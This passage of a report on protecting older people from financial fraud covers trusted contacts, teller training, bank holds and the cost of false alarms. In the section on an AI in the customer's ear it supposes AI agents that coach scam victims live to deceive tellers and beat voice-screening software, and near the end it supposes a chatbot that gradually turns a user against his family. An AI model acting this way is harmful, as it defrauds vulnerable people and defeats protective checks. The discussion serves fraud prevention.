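Suppose the surveyor has named her son as her trusted contact, and he is taking her money. When the broker calls him about an unusual withdrawal, the son says that his mother has told him about it and that the money is for a new kitchen. The firm releases the payment. The son has also learned that the firm is watching the account, and perhaps how much is left in it.

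Firms must take seriously the possibility that a trusted contact is exploiting the customer. In a sample of 1,051 Treasury reports drawn by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, 36 per cent named a family member as a suspect and 7 per cent named someone with a formal duty to look after the victim's interests, such as a guardian. Losses averaged $50,200 when the victim knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger, according to Carlin and colleagues. A relative can take money repeatedly over several years, which may explain much of the difference.

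These figures cover only cases in which a firm already suspected exploitation, and the suspected relative may not be the trusted contact the customer chose. They therefore don't show that a third of trusted contacts are thieves. The reports also date from before criminals had capable AI models, which may since have increased the share of fraud by strangers. Even so, a firm that suspects exploitation can't assume that the family is innocent.

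The payment itself often indicates whom to call. A first transfer to an unknown trading platform suggests a stranger is involved, so the son is probably a good person to call. A withdrawal to the son's own account, or one he requested under a power of attorney, suggests the son is involved, and the firm should speak to the surveyor alone or report the matter to adult protective services. If the firm places a hold, Rule 2165 lets it leave the son out of the notification only if it already suspects him, and an exploiter who keeps his name off the paperwork may look like a helpful relative.

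The surveyor can reduce this risk by choosing her contact carefully. FINRA allows her to name a joint account holder or someone with a power of attorney, but that person can already move her money, so calling them would not provide an independent check. If her son holds the power of attorney, naming her sister would give the firm someone else to ask. FINRA also lets her name different people for different accounts. The proposed single contact for all accounts would be more convenient and leave fewer accounts without a contact, but it could leave the firm with only one person to call.

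### When the customer has nobody to name

A widower with no children and no close friends may not name a trusted contact, however well the firm words the question. He could name any adult he knows, such as a neighbour or a lawyer, but not a law firm. But a neighbour he barely knows may have little influence over him, and he may have to pay the lawyer. He may talk to his broker more than to anyone else, but the contact is supposed to be someone outside the firm. FINRA runs a telephone helpline for older investors, but he would have to ring it himself, which he is unlikely to do if he believes nothing is wrong.

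Nobody appears to know how many customers have no one to name. The foundation's survey figures do not separate them from people who would rather keep their finances private, and neither does a form that offers only "yes" or "no". A third option, "I have nobody to name", would help firms tell the two groups apart. Firms could then offer customers with no one to name a regular call from a trained staff member or a meeting before any large first payment to a stranger.

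The state laws on calls and holds appeared to reduce exploitation more in counties where older people were more isolated. This is weak evidence that trusted contacts protect people without close ties. The result compares counties rather than individuals, and many people in a county with few social ties still have someone they could name as a contact. The holds, which work without a contact, may also have helped the most isolated people while the calls helped everyone else.

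Romance-baiting can combine both problems. The fraudster may be the only person the widower talks to every day, so when the broker asks whom he trusts, he may name the fraudster. FINRA's warning about a switch from a relative to a stranger would not help, because he had no contact before. If the firm later holds a payment, it must normally notify this "friend". The "friend" could even be an AI agent that answers the phone in a convincing voice. The rule requires a human adult, but FINRA does not expect firms to check a contact's age. Firms could lower this risk by calling every new contact soon after the customer names them, when no payment is at stake, and asking how the two know each other. FINRA allows these calls but does not require them. Firms could also use them to tell genuine contacts to expect another call if something goes wrong.

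## Intervention by bank tellers and shop cashiers

A widower with nobody to name as a trusted contact may still have to talk to someone before he loses his money. He usually has to go through a bank teller to withdraw a large sum in cash, and often through a shop cashier to buy gift cards. Neither knows him well or has long to talk, but they can see signs that a fraud filter can't detect, such as his hands shaking or his refusal to put down his phone.

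### How a teller interrupts a scam

A visibly shaken woman in her sixties came into a bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. The teller offered a cashier's check or a wire transfer, but she insisted on cash. India Pitts, the branch manager, took her into a private office and asked about the boat. The woman couldn't give any details, and she had left her phone in her car. AARP recounts the case in an article about BankSafe, its free training course for bank staff, which Pitts had taken earlier that year.

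After 20 minutes the woman began to tell the real story. A man posing as a county sheriff had phoned to say she faced arrest for missing jury duty, and a "captain" and a "judge" had joined the call. They told her that to stay out of jail she had to pay a $15,000 bond in cash at a cryptocurrency kiosk in a local store. Pitts asked her why the police would want cash in a kiosk, and put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the real police. Pitts also asked the woman to fetch her phone. The fraudster had been waiting on the line for 40 minutes, which seemed odd for a sheriff. The woman still had a slight doubt that it was a scam until officers at the police station told her there was no warrant.

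The case shows most of the steps a trained employee takes, in order. She notices the warning signs, which here were the woman's distress, hurry and insistence on cash. She gets the customer away from the phone so that nobody can supply the answers. Then she asks open questions, such as "How did you find the seller?" A customer with a one-line cover story can simply say yes to "Is this for a boat?", but soon runs out of prepared answers when she has to explain the details.

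Next the teller names the scam she suspects. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher et al., 2019) reports a survey of 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles consumer complaints. Of those who had already heard of the scam, 9 per cent lost money, compared with 34 per cent of the rest. A teller who describes the fake-sheriff call gives the customer that knowledge late, and it probably helps less after an hour on the phone with the "sheriff" than it would have a week earlier. She therefore also brings in a colleague or a police officer, so that the customer isn't weighing her word alone against that of a supposed captain and judge.

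After the conversation, the bank may not leave the decision entirely to the customer. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that staff in the BankSafe training programme often delayed suspicious transactions or put a hold on the account. Results from such training therefore combine the effect of the conversation with the effect of the delay or hold.

A cashier has a harder job than a teller because she doesn't know what the customer normally buys, she has a queue and no private office, and the customer may be on the phone with the fraudster. AARP has adapted its BankSafe course for retailers that sell gift cards, but the main trial of the course took place in banks and credit unions.

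### The BankSafe pilot

AARP ran that trial in 2018 with Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology, and Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* summarises the results. About 1,800 employees took part, at nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions in 11 states. Some employees took an online course of about an hour, which included videos of real cases. During the course, they played a teller and saw how much money their choices would save. A comparison group did not take the course.

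Over the next six months, trained employees kept $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, while untrained employees kept back $54,384, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training*. The trained group was larger, but it also stopped about 12 times as much per employee, $865 compared with $70.

One case may account for much of the gap. Among the programme's results, Next Avenue lists a customer who avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist. If the $900,915 includes that sum, the other trained employees together saved about $401,000, or $385 each, which is between five and six times the figure for the comparison group. If an untrained teller had stopped the same customer instead, the untrained group would have had the higher figure, at about $710 per employee. The total saved is therefore a poor measure of the training, since a single customer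 could reverse the result. The number of suspected cases that staff reported is a better measure. Trained employees reported more than four times as many, a difference that one large case can't produce, although some of the extra reports may have been false alarms.

The comparison is also uncertain. AARP and Virginia Tech do not mention random assignment in their summaries of the pilot. If managers chose their keenest staff for the training, or the branches with the most older customers, the trained group would have caught more fraud anyway. AARP has also described the result as the benefit of BankSafe over "other forms of training", but its press release compared people who took BankSafe with people who did not, regardless of any earlier training. AARP (2019) recruited nearly 100 banks and credit unions for the pilot, and firms that volunteer presumably care more about fraud than most.

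It is also unclear from the summaries who decided that a stopped withdrawal was exploitation and recorded the amount. If the employees did, a course that taught them to document cases would raise the recorded savings even if it saved no extra money. Jilenne Gunther, who runs BankSafe for AARP, co-wrote the research report, so the evaluation was not independent of the programme. AARP now estimates that organisations using the course have saved customers $400 million. According to a footnote, the estimate relies on self-reported data and the average saving in the Virginia Tech study, so it is no more reliable than the pilot.

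The pilot is also mainly evidence about relatives. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* reports that the suspect was a family member in 70 per cent of the cases in which staff halted a payment, and that most of the course deals with culprits the victim knows. These cases can be difficult because relatives often have good reasons to help an older person with her money, as American Banker's *Banks get help from AARP to spot elder abuse* points out. But a teller who suspects a nephew can ask him to wait outside, and the aunt may be relieved to talk. A customer who believes a scammer is a sheriff or her fiancé is more likely to defend him. The skills overlap, as Pitts showed, but the pilot's results don't justify expecting a twelvefold, or even a fivefold, improvement against strangers.

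It is easier to show that training helps people recognise exploitation. In *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 154 trainee health and social care workers to either a short online lesson on how experts weigh the facts of a case or no lesson. All of them judged written cases before and after. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, a further analysis of the same trial, reports that the lesson brought the trainees' decisions closer to those of the experts. But because the trial used written cases, it didn't test whether such training helps when a customer lies to a teller or demands their money.

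Recognising financial abuse may not be the main obstacle for bank staff. Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2019) surveyed 898 employees of five Irish banks for *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse*, and 66.5 per cent had at some point suspected that a customer was being financially abused. Many tellers already have suspicions but need a way to act on them without insulting the customer.

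### Half of the people whom someone tried to stop

In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 20 per cent of the people who had engaged with the scammer, for example by replying or staying on the phone, reported that an organisation had stepped in or tried to. They mentioned bank tellers and staff at money transfer firms, among others. Of those who reported an intervention, 51 per cent lost no money.

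The survey can't show that stepping in works half the time. Overall, 30 per cent of respondents engaged and lost nothing, while 23 per cent engaged and lost money. So about 57 per cent of everyone who engaged kept their money, slightly more than among those who reported an intervention. This isn't evidence that tellers make things worse, because many people who engage with a scam drop out early, after a few questions on the phone, and never meet a teller. People at a counter with gift cards are about to pay, and most of them might have gone ahead without an intervention. A fair comparison would need people who had got equally far but whom nobody questioned.

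Memory could bias the figure the other way. People whom a teller rescued will remember it, but those who brushed off a cashier's question and lost $600 may have forgotten being asked. The 51 per cent also comes from only about 150 people, all of whom had reported a scam. Investment frauds made up less than 2 per cent of the sample, so the survey provides almost no evidence about romance-baiting.

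Another finding supports outside contact more generally. Among people who engaged with an offer, those who didn't discuss it with anyone while it was going on were more likely to lose money, and so were those who had nobody to discuss it with. Isolated people may differ in other ways that explain this, but a teller at least gives them someone to talk to about the offer.

### National schemes

Under the UK's Banking Protocol, staff at banks, building societies, credit unions and Post Offices learn the warning signs of fraud and can call the police to the branch through an emergency line when they think a customer is being defrauded. It began as a London pilot in October 2016, and all 45 UK police forces had joined by March 2018, according to MoneyAge's *Banking protocol stops £25m being lost to fraud*.

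In 2025 staff made 12,034 of these calls, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The calls led to 136 arrests and prevented losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, a couple had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and returned to the branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the couple in a van and were waiting outside.

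Police can arrest a fraudster who is in a van outside, but not one who is in a call centre abroad. The first 3,682 calls under the scheme led to 197 arrests, or one for every 19 calls, according to FF News' *UK Finance*. In 2025 there was one arrest for every 88 calls. Staff may have become more willing to call, but the change is also consistent with more of the fraud being committed from a distance. Officers who can't arrest anyone can still help at the counter, because a customer who thinks she is obeying the police is more likely to listen to someone in uniform.

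The £58.8 million probably overstates what customers kept. It includes every payment stopped at the counter, although some customers will have gone home and sent the money through an app. The banks could correct for this by checking each account three months later.

Other countries' totals are even harder to credit to tellers. Malaysian banks blocked RM1.19 billion in fraudulent transactions in 2025, three times as much as the year before, and honoured 68 employees as "Bank Heroes", according to SoyaCincau's *Banks prevented RM1.19 billion in scam transactions in 2025* (2026). But that total includes transactions blocked by any means, not only by tellers. Singapore's police and banks have tried text messages instead. In one joint operation, they sent more than 3,300 alerts to over 2,700 likely victims and put the potential losses averted at more than S$46 million, according to CNA's *Over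 S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026). Texts can reach thousands of people in a day, but they don't allow follow-up questions as a conversation with a teller does, and a fraudster may have told the victim to ignore them.

The cost of intervening depends heavily on whether a person's questions work better than a warning on a screen. Losses to scams that impersonate banks or the police fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and UK Finance gives warnings some of the credit. Over the same period, losses to investment scams rose from £171.7 million to £221.5 million. Perhaps warnings work well when they can contradict a lie in one line, such as "your bank will never ask you to move money to a safe account", but badly when the scammer has befriended the victim. However, fraudsters may also have moved to more profitable scams, and banks had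 to refund most victims from October 2024, so the figures can't show whether this explanation is right.

A bank could test whether a conversation with trained staff prevents more losses than a written warning. It would hold all payments its systems had flagged for the same few hours and randomly choose which customers got the conversation and which got the warning. Because the delay would be the same for everyone, any difference in later losses would be due to the conversation.

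### When the fraudster has coached the customer

The main objection to these interventions is that the customer may lie. For a second study called *Exposed to Scams*, Honick, DeLiema and colleagues (2021) interviewed two young men who had posed as US tax officials while working in a call centre near Mumbai. The men sent their targets to shops such as Walmart or CVS to buy iTunes gift cards, and kept them on the phone throughout. They told the targets to smile and, if anyone asked, to say that the cards were presents for the family. If a target wanted to consult a friend, they told her that her case would then appear in public records.

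The same study describes "Jackie", a 19-year-old student who went to a drugstore with such a caller on the line. The cashier sensed that something was wrong and asked whether everything was all right. Jackie replied that she was just chatting with a friend. The cashier's question was easy to deflect, and the fraudster was listening to Jackie's answer.

Some fraudsters go further and make the customer suspect the employee. Chase describes a customer who got a friendly call from her "new branch manager", then a second call about unusual transactions, and then heard from a "detective". She came to believe that someone at the branch was involved in the theft. A customer who believes this may take each question from the teller as further proof.

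Neither of the two studies measured how often customers lie to staff. DeLiema and colleagues write only that fraudsters have scripts for tellers and cashiers "in many cases". Coaching a victim to lie takes a fraudster one more sentence at most, so it is probably common in scams that require a trip to a counter. It doesn't always work. The woman in Columbus also had a cover story, but she kept to it for just 20 minutes.

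One reply to the objection is that the teller only has to give the customer a reason to doubt the fraudster, not catch the lie. She can do this by describing the scam, even if the customer still insists on the boat story. JPMorgan Chase has hired a behavioural scientist, Elizabeth Huppert, who studies customers' calls with scammers and advises branch and call-centre staff. PYMNTS's *Bank Tellers Play Detective in Face of Rising Fraud* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that she aims to lower customers' trust in the scammer and raise their trust in the bank until they have "some doubt". The bank is also piloting a "scam interruption team", according to PaymentsJournal's *As cybersecurity gets smarter fraud prevention still depends on humans*. IBTimes UK's *81-Year-Old Outsmarts 'Chase Bank' Scammers After Being Told To Withdraw $9,000* reports that a teller at a branch in Scarsdale,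 New York, helped to save an 81-year-old customer from a caller who claimed to work for Chase. It also describes another customer of the same branch who was less fortunate.

To detect coaching, TIAA, a US retirement services organisation, uses software that searches transcripts of customers' phone calls for answers that sound scripted. Rick Swenson, who runs its fraud department, told a security conference that someone about to buy a retirement home in Florida usually sounds pleased, while a coached customer recites the purpose of the payment in a flat voice, according to American Banker's *Banks urged to 'shift left' to fight elder fraud*. The article gives no figures on how often the software is right. Many customers who haven't been coached also sound flat when they ring a financial firm, so a match is a better reason to ask more questions than to refuse the payment.

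Swenson also described an 87-year-old widow who wanted to move $250,000 out of her retirement account for what she thought was an investment. TIAA suspended the payment, which upset her. She agreed to cancel it only after three and a half weeks of combined effort by TIAA's staff, the local sheriff, adult protective services and the FBI. A first hold under FINRA's Rule 2165 would have expired by then, as would the speed bump FINRA has proposed. In Columbus, the fake sheriff's influence over his victim ended in about an afternoon. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the expectation that a short interruption, which is all a teller has time for, helps more against panic than against a long fraud.

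### An AI in the customer's ear

A human coach can keep only one victim on the line at a time, but an AI agent can coach many at once. At the counter, the agent could listen through the customer's earpiece. If the teller asks how she found the boat she says she is buying, the agent could give her a seller, a harbour and a reason the seller wants cash. It could also tell her to sound excited, which would defeat software that flags flat answers.

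The customer would still have to give the answers herself. A frightened woman who pauses before each answer and then describes a boat's engine in perfect detail might seem stranger to an experienced teller than one who says she doesn't know. Fraudsters could reduce this problem by having the agent rehearse the conversation with her the evening before, which would also remove the need for an earpiece.

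Getting the customer off the phone becomes more important, and harder to do politely. A teller can see a phone but may miss an earbud under long hair. Some hearing aids also play phone calls, and it would be awkward to ask an 80-year-old to take his out. A bank could routinely ask customers to switch off phones and remove earbuds before any large withdrawal, so that nobody feels accused. Staff could also write down their questions for the customer to read, so that an AI agent that is only listening to the conversation would miss them.

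Some checks don't depend on the customer's answers. The teller can ask to see the sales contract, look up the harbour, or ring the police on a number she finds herself. An AI can forge a contract but can't easily make the real police confirm a false warrant. If the teller discovers that the customer is being coached live, that is strong evidence of fraud, as the waiting phone was in Columbus, because a genuine boat seller has no need to coach a buyer at the bank.

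### Fewer payments pass a counter

Tellers can question only the customers they meet. UK Finance breaks down authorised payment scams by the channel through which the victim paid:

| Channel, 2025 | Payments | Money lost | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 5,289 | £35.8m | about £6,800 |
| Telephone banking | 3,644 | £20.3m | about £5,600 |
| Internet banking | 100,083 | £218.5m | about £2,200 |
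| Mobile banking | 410,417 | £301.8m | about £740 |

Only 1 per cent of these payments went through a branch, but they were large enough to make up 6 per cent of the money, down from 10 per cent in 2020. Mobile banking's share rose from 23 to 52 per cent over the same five years. Tellers may have caused some of the fall in branch losses, since the table leaves out payments they stopped. It also leaves out cash that victims withdrew and handed over, so tellers see more fraud than the table suggests. But the growth in losses is through other channels. Total losses to authorised scams rose by another 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

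Romance scams are particularly unlikely to reach a teller. In 2025 the average victim made nearly ten payments of about £640 each. Few people would visit a branch to send £640, and a teller who saw one such payment might not find it suspicious. A bank's computer has a record of all ten and can more easily detect the pattern, but a person must then talk to the customer.

As branches close, that person will usually be on the phone, without much of what helped Pitts. She could see the customer shaking and had a private room where no fraudster could listen. The trip to the branch also took time. A call from the bank's fraud team reaches the customer at home, perhaps with the fraudster on another line, and resembles the call that started the scam, including the name on the screen. The bank can ask the customer to hang up and ring the number on her card, but a fraudster who expects this will have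 given her a reason not to.

Banks could keep some of the benefit by asking for a face-to-face conversation only before a large first payment to a stranger. The conversation needn't happen in the bank's own branches. Post Office staff already take part in the Banking Protocol, and on a video call an employee could at least see the customer's face and ask who else is in the room. A video call may be the only option for housebound customers, but it is also where an AI coach is easiest to hide.

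## False alarms, missed cases and the cost of a pause

A bank that required a face-to-face conversation before every large first payment to a stranger would stop some fraud, but most of the customers it questioned would be paying builders, landlords and car dealers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare scams are, how well the bank can detect them, and how much an interruption burdens an honest customer.

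### Why most flags are wrong

The base rate is the share of payments that are scams. A detector's sensitivity is the share of scams it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest payments it flags. If the base rate is low, a detector can do well on both measures and still be wrong about most of the payments it flags.

Suppose a bank's customers make a million payments and 1 in 2,000 is a scam. The bank's detector flags 80 per cent of the scams and 1 per cent of the honest payments. It flags 400 of the 500 scams and misses 100. But it also flags 9,995 of the 999,500 honest payments, so only about 4 per cent of its 10,395 flags are correct. Honest payments are so much more common than scams that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

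If only 1 payment in 20,000 is a scam, the same detector flags 40 scams and about 10,000 honest payments. About 0.4 per cent of its flags are then correct, even though it works as well as before.

British figures are closer to the lower base rate. In a paper for the Treasury, UK Finance calculated that about 1 in 10,000 Faster Payments in 2021 was an authorised payment scam. The Payment Systems Regulator reported 33 per million at Santander and 35 per million at Barclays in 2023, or roughly 1 in 30,000 (*PSR publishes latest APP scams performance report for 2023*). Attempted scams must be more common, because UK Finance does not count payments that banks prevented.

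### When a pause is worth making

A pause can be worthwhile even if most flags are wrong, because a short delay may cost an honest customer very little and a scam can take a victim's savings. It is worth making when

p × e × L > (1 − p) × c + k

Here p is the chance that the flagged payment is a scam, e is the chance that the pause stops the scam, and L is the loss if the scam payment goes through. The cost of the pause to a customer whose payment is genuine is c, and the bank's cost of handling the flag is k.

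Suppose the average scam takes $10,000, a pause prevents half of the scams it interrupts, and handling costs nothing. If 1 payment in 2,000 is a scam, each flag saves $192 on average, and pausing is worthwhile if a false alarm costs the customer less than about $200. A two-minute phone call costs far less than that, but a three-day hold costs more if it delays a deposit and the customer loses a flat.

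With 1 scam in 20,000 payments, the break-even cost falls to about $20. The average saving per flag is also about $20. If the bank spent that much on staff time for each flag, the pause would not be worth making, even if honest customers didn't mind it.

The value of e is the hardest to estimate. The figure of one half used here is an assumption, and the survey in which 51 per cent of people kept their money after someone stepped in cannot confirm it. UK Finance describes a woman of 76 who answered a newspaper advertisement about making money from bitcoin. Her bank blocked her account several times and called the police to the branch, but each time she went in and had the block removed. She lost £262,000. A more sensitive detector would not have helped her, because the bank had already spotted the danger.

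A bank can make its detector stricter to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more scams. Suppose the stricter version flags 200 of the 500 scams and about 2,000 honest payments. About 9 per cent of its flags are right, more than twice the original rate. If a false alarm costs $300, the stricter detector is better, with a net gain of about $400,000 compared with the original's net loss of $1 million. A bank should accept more false alarms when each one costs less. At $100 each, the original detector is better because it catches twice as many scams, and its net gain is about $1 million compared with $800,000 for the stricter one.

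Banks bear only part of these costs. An American bank bears little of L, so it will tend to pause too rarely. A British bank that must refund its customer bears much of L but only part of c, so it may pause too often.

AI could make scams more common but lower the average loss, because scammers could cheaply approach people with modest savings. If scams doubled to 1 in 1,000 payments and the average loss fell to $2,500, the break-even cost of a false alarm would halve to about $100. Banks would then have a reason to interrupt more people, but only if each pause cost less.

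### A cheap question before a long hold

A bank can keep long holds for the payments it has the strongest reasons to suspect. Suppose it first asks all 10,395 flagged customers a few questions, and the answers leave 75 per cent of the scams and 5 per cent of the honest payments under suspicion. That is 300 scams and about 500 honest payments, so a hold at this second stage has a much better chance of being right:

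| Base rate | Flags that are right | Break-even cost of a false alarm | Right after the questions | Break-even cost of a hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 4% | $200 | 38% | $3,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.4% | $20 | 6% | $300 |

If a hold costs an honest customer $300, then at the higher base rate, holding every flagged payment would save victims $2 million but cost honest customers $3 million, a net loss of $1 million. If the bank asked the questions first, the holds would save victims $1.5 million and cost honest customers $150,000. The questions would cost about another $20,000 if answering them took $2 of each customer's time. The bank would let 100 more scams through, but the net gain would be about $1.3 million.

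The Australian bank Westpac uses a design of this kind. When its app flags a payment as a likely scam, the customer answers questions, which Westpac says takes less than a minute. The questions depend on the customer's earlier answers, and the bank refuses the payment if the answers suggest that it is very probably a scam (iTnews, *Westpac uses AI to challenge suspected payments to scammers*). Refusing a payment is a stronger measure than holding it, so it needs better evidence.

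Most cases don't need a long hold. UK Finance reports that one British bank willing to hold payments resolved 92 per cent of confirmed scam alerts on the same day, while about 5 per cent took longer than the next business day. Those slower cases may be disproportionately important, since they probably include many romance and investment scams.

Coaching is the main weakness of this design. If a fraudster or an AI agent coached customers to answer so well that only 30 per cent of the 400 flagged scams stayed under suspicion, 120 would reach the hold. A bank therefore shouldn't let good answers clear every payment. UK Finance suggests looking for a combination of signs, such as a payment of nearly all the customer's savings to a firm outside the UK's name-checking service, at a destination with a growing number of fraud reports. The customer's answers can't change any of these signs, so the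 bank could hold such a payment whatever the customer said.

A hold can also cover only part of the money. The American Securities Association proposed partial holds, limited restrictions on trading or closer monitoring as alternatives to locking customers out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026). If a broker sent $5,000 of a suspicious $80,000 withdrawal and held the rest, a customer who wasn't being scammed could pay her most urgent bills, and a victim would lose far less than the full amount.

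### What banks and regulators have measured

No regulator appears to have published how many legitimate payments banks stop by mistake. Before the UK introduced the power to delay payments, HM Treasury estimated that 2.7 to 16.4 million payments, or 0.04 to 0.24 per cent of the total, raise a potential fraud alert. The figure in an earlier draft was 16 to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error. Even the highest corrected rate is about a quarter of the rate in the illustration, so British banks probably raise false alarms less often than the detector there, though they may also miss more scams.

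The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's cost estimates, asked the Treasury to explain more clearly how it had divided these alerts between scams and "false flags". The Treasury put the net benefit of the delay power at £87.7 million, all of it from lower refunds and fewer excess charges. It discussed the risk to honest customers but gave it no monetary value, which is equivalent to setting c to zero in the decision rule.

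The Payment Systems Regulator, which was behind the UK refund duty, estimated the cost of delaying honest payments in *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). No respondents to its consultation supplied a false-alarm figure, so it assumed that banks would delay 10, 20 or 30 honest payments for every fraudulent one. Assuming delays of two, three or five working days and interest rates of 5, 8 or 10 per cent, respectively, it estimated the cost at £2 million, £9.6 million or £30 million a year.

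The net benefit of the refund duty, £17 million to £29 million a year, left out honest customers' lost time. Subtracting the middle estimate of that cost would reduce the benefit to between about £7 million and £19 million, and subtracting the highest would eliminate it. The regulator considered the highest figure extreme because it combines the worst case on all three counts. But the method counts only interest. It puts the cost of holding a £10,000 payment for three days at just under £10, which may be too much for a transfer between savings accounts and is far too little for a deposit on a house.

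Three years later, Frontier Economics still had no comparable figures from firms on how many payments they held, how many of those were genuine or how long payments took. One firm said it had held more payments after the refund duty began, but that fewer genuine ones were now triggering its checks. The UK's financial ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays, which suggests that most are tolerable, although customers delayed by a few hours may not bother to complain.

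No estimate of c exists for the longest holds. FINRA says it cannot gauge the indirect costs of its proposal, but that they would probably increase with the length of the hold and that some customers might move to other firms.

Banks publish how many customers abandon a payment after an alert, but this is not the number of scams stopped. One Australian bank reported that customers had abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a check showed that the payee's name did not match the account. Just over 10,000 of those payments, about 2 per cent, were going to accounts on a financial-crime list, according to the Australian Banking Association's *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026). Some of the rest may have been going to criminals whose accounts were not yet listed, but others will have been typing errors, which the check is also meant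 to catch.

A customer's silence is just as hard to interpret. Westpac blocked certain online card payments to overseas shops and invited customers to get in touch if the purchase was genuine. Finextra's *Westpac automatically blocks payments to suspected scammers* reports that in over 99 per cent of cases they did not. The trial focused on sellers of diet pills, and the blocked payments averaged about A$110, so some customers may have wanted the pills but not enough to call the bank.

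UK Finance reports that one British bank cancelled any flagged payment it could not clear by the next business day, which came to 38 per cent of the payments it had flagged. Customers resubmitted 8 per cent of the flagged payments, and the bank never learned what happened to the other 30 per cent. Those customers may have recognised a scam, given up on an honest purchase or paid the fraudster through another firm. The bank would learn much of this from a short follow-up call a month later.

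### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms do not fall evenly on customers. If 5 per cent of a bank's customers receive half of its false alarms, they each get, on average, 19 times as many as other customers, even though the overall false-alarm rate is only 1 per cent.

Firms told Frontier Economics that they aim their checks at cryptocurrency, international payments and customers who seem easy to deceive. One said it focused on people who were not good with technology and "the elderly with a lot of balance in their account". Older victims lose more per scam, which is a reason to check older customers more closely. But an older customer helping a grandchild buy a car will face more questions than a 40-year-old making the same payment.

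Migrants who send money home are probably another such group, though no figures separate them out. A nurse in Leeds might send £300 a month to her mother in Manila. If her mother needs an operation one month, the nurse might send £4,000 to a hospital she has never paid before. That payment looks much like a scam because it is urgent, international, unusually large and to a new payee. Delaying it would also do more harm than delaying her usual payments.

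The same flag can harm one customer much more than another. Respondents warned the Payment Systems Regulator that people who are not online or struggle with technology may not manage to answer a message about a suspicious payment. A check that takes others a minute may therefore hold up their money for days. A consumer organisation told Frontier Economics about a woman whose account was frozen when she could barely leave home and relied on online banking. Businesses worry about missing payroll, but in the UK they can agree with their bank to opt out of the delay power, which individuals cannot do.

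A bank that uses one average value for c will overlook these differences. It could reduce the burden on the nurse by recording that she has confirmed her mother's account and no longer questioning the usual £300. But it should not exempt larger payments to that account, because victims of romance-baiting also pay the same person repeatedly and confidently.

### How repeated alerts teach people to click through

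British banks routinely warn customers who are paying somebody new, which is about 10 per cent of all payments, according to UK Finance. That is roughly 1,000 warnings for every scam that succeeded in 2021. Even if each warning had a 4 per cent chance of being right, as in the illustration, a customer's first ten would have about a two-in-three chance of all being false, and she might reasonably expect the next to be false too.

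Only 33 per cent of UK adults in a survey said they read fraud warnings before paying, and three-quarters thought that delaying payments for up to 72 hours was ineffective, according to The Paypers' *Research by Tunic Pay, Opinium shows banks' scam warnings fail to stop*. Tunic Pay, the anti-fraud company that commissioned the survey, has a commercial interest in showing that banks' existing methods fail. The survey also didn't test whether people ignore warnings because earlier ones were false or for another reason, such as being in a hurry.

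Customers abandoned 12 per cent of the payments for which National Australia Bank's app showed a real-time alert, according to NAB (2023). The bank showed these alerts on payments that raised concerns about a scam, which may be why customers took more notice of them than they would of a warning on every new payee.

Extra steps can also put people off legitimate payments. One payment company told Frontier Economics that customers paying shops directly from their bank accounts sometimes had to click through six to 16 screens. When one bank began asking for a card reader on first payments to a shop, the share of customers completing payment fell by about 10 percentage points. The company has an interest in quicker payments, but a drop that large would mean many abandoned purchases, few of them likely to be scams.

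Fatigue lowers e in the decision rule. If false alarms made customers half as likely to heed the next warning, the break-even cost in the first illustration would fall from $200 to $100. Each needless alert therefore also harms future victims, and a bank misses this harm if it counts only the seconds a warning takes to dismiss.

Customers can't click through a hold, but they can learn how to end one. If a bank questions a customer every time she chooses "investment" as the reason for a payment, she may start choosing "family" to save time. The bank would then find it harder to distinguish her from a victim whom a fraudster has coached to give that answer.

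## From payments to conversations: where a pause could be placed

By the time a bank questions a payment, the persuasion is usually over. Swenson of TIAA told the security conference that banks learn of most scams at the moment a customer tries to move money, with little to separate a fraudulent request from a legitimate one. He and Lisa Plaggemier, of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance, want phone networks and online platforms to step in earlier, American Banker reports. The case for extending pauses from payments to AI-driven manipulation rests on an argument with three premises:

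1. Pauses on payments reduce harm.
2. They do so because an intermediary sees a distinct, consequential act before it takes effect.
3. Manipulation by AI also passes through intermediaries that can see such acts.
4. Comparable pauses should therefore reduce the harm from AI manipulation.

### How far the argument carries

Some evidence suggests that pausing payments reduces harm. Reported exploitation fell modestly after US states let brokers hold payments and call relatives, but the calls may have caused most of the decline. If so, an AI company or phone maker that copied only the delay would leave out the more effective measure.

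The second premise fits most payments well, because a payment happens at one moment and the customer loses nothing until the money leaves. But there are exceptions. Swenson described a couple who lost $2.5 million in a year by buying gold bars and leaving them in their mailbox for a fake government courier. Their financial institution found out long after the money had gone. It could presumably see their payments to gold dealers, but such payments are legal and often sensible, and the loss came later, when the couple left the gold in the mailbox.

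Other harms may involve no such act. Suppose a man of 40 talks to a chatbot every night for six months and gradually comes to believe that his sister is turning their mother against him. No single message changed his mind, so holding back any one of them would not have prevented the belief. A belief also takes effect as it forms, so it can't be delayed the way a payment can.

His dependence on the chatbot is easier to measure. The app and his phone both record that he now spends four hours a night talking to the chatbot, and either could interrupt him after two. But the harm doesn't come from any particular hour, so any limit would be arbitrary, and he can start again the next evening.

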